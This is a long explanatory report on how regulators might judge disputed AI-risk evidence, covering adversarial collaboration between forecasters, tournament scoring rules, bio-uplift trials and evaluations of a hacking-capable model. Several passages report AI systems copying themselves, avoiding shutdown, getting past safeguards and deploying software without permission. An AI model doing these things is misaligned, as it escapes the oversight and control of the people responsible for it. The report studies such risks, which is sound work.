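value of discrimination = disagreement now − expected disagreement once the answer is known

Disagreement here means the accuracy each person would gain by adopting the other's estimate if the other were right. The pair usually disagree about how likely the event is, so the researchers combine their two probabilities using the geometric mean of odds. A positive result means that finding out whether the event happens should bring the pair closer together on average, while a negative result means it should drive them further apart.

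### The best shared crux

The question that did most to bring opponents together was whether the evaluation group METR, or a similar project, will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The next-best question came top for only seven pairs.

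Rosenberg and colleagues describe a typical pair, a sceptic called Blake whose estimate is 0.2% and a concerned participant called Yael whose estimate is 22.9%. Their combined probability of a positive finding is 22%. If the finding is positive, Yael's estimate rises to 30.5% and Blake's to 0.22%, so the gap widens to about 30 percentage points. If it is not, Yael's estimate falls to 19.4%, Blake's hardly changes, and the gap narrows to 19 points. On average the gap shrinks by about 1 point, which is roughly 5% of the disagreement on the researchers' scale.

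The best shared crux would thus leave about 95% of the disagreement in place. Most of the convergence would come from evaluators finding nothing, which nobody can be sure of until the end of 2030. If evaluators did find something, some of the concerned participants would be more worried because dangerous AI had arrived sooner than they expected, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught it in time.

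A positive finding could come earlier, but people may dispute whether it meets the terms, which require all three abilities in real-world conditions or a close simulation. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly available models had created working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute found that the best models could do many parts of self-replication, such as renting cloud computers, but struggled to pass identity checks and keep their copies running. It judged that they posed no credible threat. Neither finding met the question's terms, and both concern models much weaker than those of late 2026, so they are a poor guide to what evaluators would conclude now. What counts as avoiding shutdown is also unclear. Renting servers from several companies, so that one copy survives if another is switched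 off, is much easier than hiding in a data centre whose owners are looking for the model.

Even a striking advance in AI may not change the two groups' disagreement about its danger. Participants also forecast whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list, or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%. If AI did solve such a problem, the median forecasts of catastrophe were 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics, the same as each group's median forecast of catastrophe at the end of the project.

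People may not update as they predict. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet several lowered those estimates within weeks because politicians were paying attention. The conditional forecasts were also unstable. For one question, participants estimated the chance of catastrophe if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. The concerned group's median estimate was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. With more time, they treated the disasters as mildly reassuring rather than as a reason for alarm.

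For each group, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named AI alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the concerned group's median estimate would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to increase the disagreement by about 10%. The participants were probably assuming that people whose reasoning they trusted would change their minds only for good reasons, rather than planning to follow the crowd. They didn't extend that trust to the other side, so in the philosophers' terms, the two groups didn't regard each other as epistemic peers.

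### The record in other fields

Opponents elsewhere rarely convert one another either. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects, mostly in the behavioural sciences. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers, such as that each theory held under different conditions. Nobody thought the results had favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent hadn't changed their views enough. Even so, 27 of the 29 would consider another adversarial collaboration. All of them came from projects that had led to a publication or were close to one, so the survey leaves out collaborations that collapsed and probably makes the method look better than it is.

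Opponents often reach a mixed verdict even when they collect a great deal of data. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) tested three rival hypotheses about political ideology and resistance to evidence on 6,181 people. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, rigidity-of-extremes, or symmetry*, they reported mixed results.

The best-known recent case is a test of two theories of consciousness, which a consortium called Cogitate published in *Nature* in 2025. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the front of the brain playing a central part. According to integrated information theory, consciousness lies in how parts of the brain affect one another, mainly towards the back. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions beforehand, and researchers committed to neither theory recorded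 brain activity in 256 people. Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchrony between areas at the back of the brain while someone looked at an image, and the researchers didn't find it. The workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front when the image disappeared, and they mostly didn't find that either. Leading supporters of both theories kept their views, but each theory now has a failed prediction on record that its own supporters had approved.

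Two opposing camps of researchers moved closer together in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). They disagreed about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, and whether people do so even more when the faces belong to a minority in their own community. Language models sorted the camps' claims, identified the main conflicts and drafted experiments, which the researchers then refined. The experiments showed that people do overestimate more when the faces belong to a local minority, and the camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged after they saw the results. The study didn't include a collaboration without AI for comparison, so the language models may not have caused the convergence. The question was also narrow enough for two experiments to answer.

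The participants in the AI-risk project had plenty of ideas for tests, so help with designing them would probably have made little difference. They had no results to examine, because the project ended once they had made their predictions. In Kahneman's procedure, opponents go on to run the experiment and look at the data. The project's failure to bring participants' views closer together is therefore weak evidence against the full method. The evidence for the method, however, comes largely from its advocates, since Philip Tetlock co-wrote the AI-risk report, the survey of scholars and the study that used language models.

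### Do small, selected groups exaggerate the deadlock?

The institute chose participants because they disagreed and deliberately passed over people in the middle, so the gap between the two medians is weak evidence of how far apart experts are in general. With 11 people on each side, a median can shift if a couple of people change their minds, and most of the cruxes were too close together to rank reliably. The groups also differed in background. Most of the sceptics were generalists, while the concerned participants knew the field and often came from a community that already took the danger seriously. Machine-learning researchers who doubt the danger for technical reasons might have raised other arguments and found better cruxes.

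The finding that discussion didn't close the gap is better supported. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other during four months of discussion in the larger tournament, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The two results aren't fully independent because the project's sceptics came from that tournament. People with extreme views may also be unusually hard to persuade, or eight weeks on a team may have made them more loyal to it. The project supports the modest conclusion that two months of good conversation won't bring committed opponents into agreement. It didn't test whether the same conversation would sway undecided experts, whose views may matter more to a regulator.

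### What opponents can produce without agreeing

Regulators can at least use the project to see which evidence is not worth waiting for. The median member of each group would learn nothing about catastrophe from finding out whether US economic growth had averaged 4% a year until 2030, or whether AI had become a partisan issue. A government that waits for AI's economic effects to become clear before deciding would be waiting for evidence that neither side thinks is relevant.

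The two groups also agreed on some warning signs. One question described an AI that, without being asked, writes software that is better than it is at writing AI software, and deploys it without permission. All but one of the participants would be more worried if this happened, and the other's estimate wouldn't change. Opponents could therefore help choose a capability threshold even if they never agree on the size of the risk or on a risk threshold. They might still disagree about how strong the response should be, since the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe would rise only to about 0.2%, compared with 30% for the median concerned participant.

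Some of the sceptics were more worried about AI than the name suggests. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity. The two groups' median estimates for a disaster of that size this century were 1% and 32%, so on that sceptic's view, the difference between the groups shouldn't affect policy.

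## Do forecasting tournaments show whom to believe?

If opponents can't persuade each other, a regulator could ask which of them has been right more often. Forecasting tournaments are designed to produce the kind of track record Goldman recommended looking at. Many people give probabilities for the same events, and the organiser scores each person once the outcomes are known.

### How a tournament scores a forecast

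The usual measure is the Brier score. For one event it is

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that some AI model will pass a certain hacking test by June. If one does, the forecaster scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. If none does, the score is 0.49. Someone who said 50% scores 0.25 either way.

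The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. For someone who believes the probability is q but reports p, the expected score is

q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p² = (p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so (p − q)² is purely a penalty for misreporting. A forecaster who believes 70% but says 90% to look bold adds 0.04 to their expected penalty. Organisers can easily remove this incentive to be honest. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, is not proper, so forecasters there can sometimes improve their expected score by misreporting their beliefs.

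Tournaments have worked well on questions that resolve soon. A US intelligence research agency ran one on geopolitical events, which is where superforecasters got their name. The winning team's best combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% on 86.2% of all daily forecasts, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014).

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

Few people will work hard on a forecast that will be scored after they die. Forecasts of extinction pose a worse problem, because a forecaster can collect a prize only if humanity survives, and then the best score goes to whoever said 0%. A scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts about hacking tests would therefore reward people for saying there is no risk of extinction.

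The Brier score also barely distinguishes between small probabilities. Someone who believes 1% but says 0.1% expects to worsen their score by 0.00008, less than a hundredth of the penalty for believing 70% but saying 60%. But the tenfold error is the one that matters to a regulator with a 1% threshold. Organisers cannot simply score nearer events instead, because, as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) observe in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

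In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a way to score forecasts without waiting for the event. The organiser divides strong forecasters into two separate groups and pays each person according to how close their answer comes to the other group's median.

Rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers may not reward the truth. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and that modelling would lead them to the same figure, their only way to win is to do it too.

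Organisers can limit collusion fairly well by keeping team membership secret, and laziness by having judges assess people's written reasons. Private information is harder to deal with, because a forecaster who knows something the other group doesn't gains by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues would use large teams to make this less likely. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%.

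The serious difficulty for reciprocal scoring is a mistake that the whole group shares. Its formal argument assumes that each person's evidence is noisy but unbiased, so their best guess about the truth is also their best guess about everyone else's answer. But someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% and expects the other group to say 1% has an incentive to write 1%. Karger and colleagues reply that people with strong records are unlikely to be biased. For AI catastrophe, that reply is close to circular because it assumes that a record on short-run questions is informative about catastrophe, which is what a regulator wants to find out.

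Their experiment doesn't settle this. They asked 1,284 people recruited online ten questions on topics such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, all with answers less than four weeks away. One group competed for prizes based on Brier scores, and another for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters. A third group's prizes were drawn at random. The first two groups' central estimates were about equally accurate, and both beat the third group's. On a measure that used their full ranges, the Brier group did slightly better than the panel group. So rewarding people for closeness to a panel gets them to try, at least when the panel is skilled.

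### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. For dates after 2030, they gave their own forecasts and predicted those of the experts and superforecasters. The organisers paid bonuses to people who predicted others' forecasts well and wrote persuasive reasons.

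These median estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and a post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. As in the LEAP survey, a catastrophe means an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Extinction means fewer than 5,000 survivors.

| Event | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 20% | 9% |
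| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 6% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI rows come from about 30 AI specialists and 88 superforecasters. Despite the gap between the two groups, both gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 for reducing such risks.

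Karger and colleagues suggest that neither side persuaded the other because people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they don't risk being embarrassed by the result. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. However, forecasters without this bias would show the same pattern if they expected dangerous systems to arrive later.

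The tournament's format probably made agreement harder. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement described waiting more than a week for feedback, reading hurried notes, and working with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. But the adversarial collaboration that followed didn't produce agreement either, even though it had video calls and small groups.

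People who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the top fifth on this measure put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for all AI experts. This is weak evidence for the lower estimates. The top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters scored better overall only because they were better at predicting one another, which may just mean that they knew one another. People also tend to use their own opinion as a guide to everyone else's, so scoring them on how well they predict others' forecasts partly rewards holding a typical opinion.

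### The first 38 answers

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
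| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups predicted slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters underestimated it by much more. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of progress over the superforecasters' by a factor of about 65 (the product of the ratios between the two columns). But they aren't independent, because all four follow from language models improving faster than expected. If we count them as a single surprise, the factor is more like two to four.

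The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both AI and climate technology, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate technology.

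Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Both were far more accurate than the educated members of the public who answered the same questions, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, but the medians still didn't beat the trend formula.

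The institute then checked whether forecasters who were more accurate on short-run questions gave higher or lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero.

This weakens the case for trusting whoever forecast best, but it doesn't prove that skill at short-run forecasting is useless for judging catastrophic risk. Thirty-eight questions may be too few to rank people whose scores are so close, and they may have been the wrong questions. Avital Morris, writing with the institute, notes that experts and superforecasters agreed on many of the short-run questions but disagreed strongly about the risks those questions were meant to foreshadow. Where the two groups made the same forecast, the outcome couldn't show which group had better judgment.

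On this evidence, a regulator has no good reason to discount worried experts because superforecasters disagree with them, or to dismiss superforecasters because they failed to predict the Olympiad result. To judge what models will be able to do next year, it is more sensible to look at the trend and a panel's median than to search for the one person with the best record.

AI forecasters won't remove the difficulty of deciding whom to believe about AI risk. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professionals outperformed the ten best AI systems in a tournament, but by a margin that could easily be due to chance. Alexander notes that researchers still have to learn how far the AI systems' success carries over to other kinds of question.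 An AI system's excellent record on elections therefore leaves much the same uncertainty about its forecasts of AI risk as a superforecaster's record does.

### Who misjudged the speed of AI?

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who also sits on the LEAP panel, compared a wider range of forecasters in October 2026. These are some of the misses that Todd found:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
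| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes with 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
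| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had expected more progress than most forecasters on the first two, so the typical forecaster missed by more. The 2054 date is the median forecast from a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers. It was off by almost three decades, even though the survey took place less than two years before the event. Todd had given the event a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

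Company leaders, whom many people accused of hype, came closest. Events they predicted would happen in six months took between six and 18. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered wildly aggressive, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by then, although overall progress has been 70–90% as fast as the scenario described. A regulator who had discounted the leaders' forecasts because of their financial interest would have ended up further from the truth. The leaders also had an advantage over outsiders, since they could see models that weren't public yet.

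Todd's comparison is less rigorous than a tournament because the groups answered different questions at different times, and Todd chose which forecasts to include. Some forecasters also did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. The same forecasters expected 62% on the hacking test Cybench, but the best model got 82%, so they underestimated the ability that matters most for setting a cyberattack threshold.

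### Does underestimating AI mean underestimating the danger?

It is tempting to conclude that people who were too slow about AI's abilities must be too relaxed about its dangers. The inference has something to it, but less than it seems. An estimate of extinction risk has two main parts:

P(extinction) = P(advanced AI) × P(extinction if advanced AI) + P(no advanced AI) × P(extinction if no advanced AI)

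Faster progress makes advanced AI more likely, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens afterwards, which is where most of the disagreement lies. After the 2022 tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that AI able to replace human labour cheaply had arrived by 2070. The median superforecaster's estimate rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median expert's from 2% to 6%. The gap between the two groups therefore narrowed from ninefold to sixfold when both assumed the same technology.

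By the superforecasters' own reasoning, their error about capabilities therefore justifies raising their estimate about fourfold, which still leaves it well below the experts' estimate. The error could justify a larger increase if AI arrives long before 2070, because governments would have less time to prepare. The LEAP experts put the probability of catastrophe by 2050 five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, which suggests that they think speed matters a good deal.

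AI has made a surprising advance by solving a great open problem in mathematics. In the adversarial collaboration, both camps' median forecasts implied that such an advance should leave the risk of catastrophe unchanged. Treating it as a refutation of the sceptics therefore assumes a connection that neither camp accepted beforehand.

A better argument for the inference is that both errors might have the same cause. If superforecasters missed the progress because they assume that the world changes slowly, and they give low estimates of catastrophe for the same reason, the first mistake is some evidence of the second. Todd also mispredicted AI progress, but describes narrower causes. Todd wasn't sure that the faster trend since 2024 would last, and hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone could correct both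 mistakes without learning anything about whether people can control AI.

Forecasters have also predicted AI's effects on the world more accurately than its test scores, or have overestimated the effects where they underestimated the scores. Most expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and were right. According to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, people in an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. The exceptions are revenue and AI's share of work, which reached 5.7% at the end of 2025 when most people had expected 4%.

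Forecasts of harm would be better evidence than any of these. If AI progress is rapid and cybercrime losses in 2031 reach $150 billion, roughly double the LEAP experts' median forecast, the experts will have underestimated the harm that a given level of ability causes, and it would be reasonable to doubt their other estimates of harm too. The evidence would be stronger if the forecasters who expected the slowest progress in capabilities also underestimated the losses the most. If losses stay near $40 billion while models keep improving faster than expected, the inference from capability to danger will look much weaker, at least for crimes that defenders can learn from.

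## What happens when testers disagree about the same capability?

Testers disagree even about what a model can do now, which ought to be easier to settle than what harm it will cause. In February 2026, two research teams reported on beginners who had used the same generation of AI models for biology. One found a large benefit on computer-based problems, and the other found no significant benefit in a laboratory. Two months later, people began arguing about whether Anthropic's Mythos Preview was a leap in hacking ability or mostly hype.

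### Four kinds of test

The quickest test is a question benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers that testers can put to every new model. It can't show whether a person could act on the answers, and it stops being useful once the best models score close to the maximum. In red-teaming, testers try to bring out a model's dangerous abilities or get past its safeguards. One success proves the ability exists, but a failure may only mean the testers gave up too early. Neither result shows how often a typical criminal would succeed.

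A controlled uplift trial measures uplift directly by randomly giving some people an AI model and others only their usual resources, then comparing how they do. Trials take months and cover only people who volunteer, working on tasks that are safe to set. For hacking, testers also build simulated attack environments, practice networks where a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. These show whether the model can chain many steps together, but the result depends on how well the designers chose to defend the network.

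In biology, much of the argument starts from the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, many with images. Its makers wrote the questions with 57 virologists and tried to make the answers hard to find online. Virologists then answered the questions in their own specialities. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by people involved in the work, OpenAI's GPT-4o did better than 53% of these experts, and its later model o3 scored in the 95th percentile.

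According to the commentary, only a few hundred people from top virology programmes have had such skills, so if AI gives those skills to hundreds of millions of people, the chance that somebody deliberately releases a virus grows by orders of magnitude. This assumes that having the answers is the same as having the skill. Nearly all of the predicted increase depends on that assumption, which a benchmark can't test.

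### Two studies of beginners

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered many questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and most of them did a single long task, either with AI or with only the internet.

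Beginners' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times. The headline result, that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is really an odds ratio. On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners' accuracy rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the experts' 22.2%. Everyone's scores look low because an answer counted only if it picked out every true statement in a list. The comparison with experts may favor the beginners, since the experts had 15 to 30 minutes a question and the researchers meant the beginners to have ample time.

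AI didn't help with every task. On a long virology design task, the internet group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI had little to add because everyone doing that task had received the key scientific article. They also report that 89.6% of participants with AI didn't mention any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly reduce misuse. That conclusion seems too strong, because the participants were answering test questions and the 89.6% would include anyone who never encountered a safeguard.

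The other team tested people in a real laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups, with 77 allowed to use AI models and the internet and 76 allowed to use only the internet. Their tasks modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a stand-in virus, and staff gave them no instructions or technical help. Earlier hands-on studies had involved ten people or fewer.

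Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the success rate by about three quarters, multiplied it by more than two and a half, or had an effect anywhere in between.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the outside forecasters they consulted had also expected far more people to finish. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

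The secondary outcomes mostly favoured AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest in keeping cells alive and growing, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. However, the study compared the groups on several tasks and used two ways of deciding whom to count, so one significant result could be due to chance.

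The researchers also tracked 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the steps come in sequences, and someone who gets to a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. In an analysis they devised after seeing the results, the researchers pooled everything and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

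Both studies can be right because they measured different things. The first measured whether people could find an answer, and the laboratory trial measured whether they could make an experiment work. The age of the models doesn't explain the difference, since both studies used models of the same generation, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. If AI had raised the odds of success in the laboratory by the factor of 4.16 found in the first study, starting from 6.6%, about 17 of the 77 people would have finished, but four did. A benefit that large in the laboratory is therefore unlikely, at least for novices using mid-2025 models, but the trial provides little evidence about whether there was a smaller one.

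### Bad advice or lack of skill?

Better answers didn't lead to better experiments, and many people's first explanation was that laboratory work takes hands-on skill that no chatbot can supply. Some of the trial's findings fit this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI users found AI less helpful in week 8 than in week 2. Another possible explanation is that the participants used the models badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to look at. But the people who used AI most did no better than the rest.

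A third explanation is that the models gave wrong advice. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One task required people to choose the right DNA and method before starting work at the bench. The trial had recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used a combination in their final attempt that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, which is 41% of those 29 but 21% of the 56, so bench work was less of an obstacle than the trial's original count suggested.

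Rodriguez and colleagues admit that people who chose wrongly might have failed in the lab anyway, and the 29 were probably more able than average, so 41% is best read as an upper limit. More important for thresholds, they also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants and handle badly worded questions better. The trial's reassuring result could hold for years if the main barrier was lack of skill, but it may already be out of date if the main barrier was bad advice.

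Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of that size with 2026 models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run its own laboratory studies. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports AISI's conclusions that novices with AI "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" and that non-experts with AI are almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet.

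Neither conclusion contradicts the trial. Writing a plan comes before the bench work, and some novices in the trial succeeded with AI, as did some without it. A claim that people can do something with AI doesn't establish how many could have done it without AI. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue from examples in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. Their examples don't show how much the risk has grown, although a trial of paid students can't refute their claim.

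Much of the newer testing measures what models can do by themselves. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, reports that OpenAI had GPT-6.2 predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments, and that an outside group, Sequitur Research, examined how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone. In November 2026 OpenAI also released a benchmark of 100 routine tasks that use raw laboratory data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that earlier benchmarks relied on charts and images picked for scientific papers, which can be much tidier than what a scientist sees at the bench. These tests may predict uplift better than the older ones, but it would take another trial to find out.

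### The dispute over Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to the summary of the announcement in CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had by itself found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described "a leap" in both finding and exploiting flaws, and gave access only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The restricted access made the claim hard to check. A sceptic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* didn't doubt some of the results, but complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and that nobody had made clear what part humans had played.

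AISI did get access. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. It was the first model to finish the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that Anterola and colleagues use for their proposed threshold. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed to finish a second simulation, of an industrial system.

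The practice network had no active defenders, and the exercise didn't penalize the model for setting off alarms and assumed that the attacker was already inside the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

In May, AISI tested a newer version, which finished the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial system in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from 3 to 6 successes on the company network could easily be luck on its own, but finishing the industrial system for the first time makes a real improvement more likely.

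People who disagreed about Mythos' cyber capabilities had been arguing about two different models under one name. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June, explains that some test results came from an early internal version, while the organisations in Anthropic's programme had a much stronger one. Sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview and had been released without causing a catastrophe. They were right about the early version, but several of the tests in those comparisons were by then too easy to distinguish between the best models.

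Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of hacking tests, including newer and harder ones, into one index. On this index, the stronger version of Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead (1 to 5). Most of the tests measure how well a model can exploit a flaw, so the results largely settle the half of Anthropic's claim that concerns exploitation.

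The other half, about finding flaws, is unresolved. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This rise is weaker evidence for Mythos Preview than it seems, because Anthropic's programme came with up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and a search on that scale with an older model might have found many of the same flaws.

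The people who used the model also disagreed. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, judged it as good as an elite security researcher. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. Both assessments could be right, because other AI tools had already searched curl and may have left little to find. The startup AISLE reported that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But recognising a flaw someone else has found can be much easier than finding it among millions of lines of code.

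Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage may be mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, counts finding flaws among the model's "significant advances". Researchers lack a test that measures this skill alone and still challenges the best models, so neither reading can yet be shown to be wrong.

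A regulator can apply a capability threshold without settling whether a model arrived ahead of schedule. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Mythos did not break the trend, given its size and the time that had passed, but that AI had nonetheless become dangerous enough at hacking to cross a threshold.

### Why these disputes last

A low score can always mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. AISI's results were still improving when the model reached its limit on computation. On several of the tests Zhang and colleagues used, models working alone beat beginners who had help from models. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) asked AI agents to choose the next experiment at 20 real decision points from laboratory records. The best two met only about 41% of the grading criteria, but one-sentence hints showed that the agents had knowledge they weren't using.

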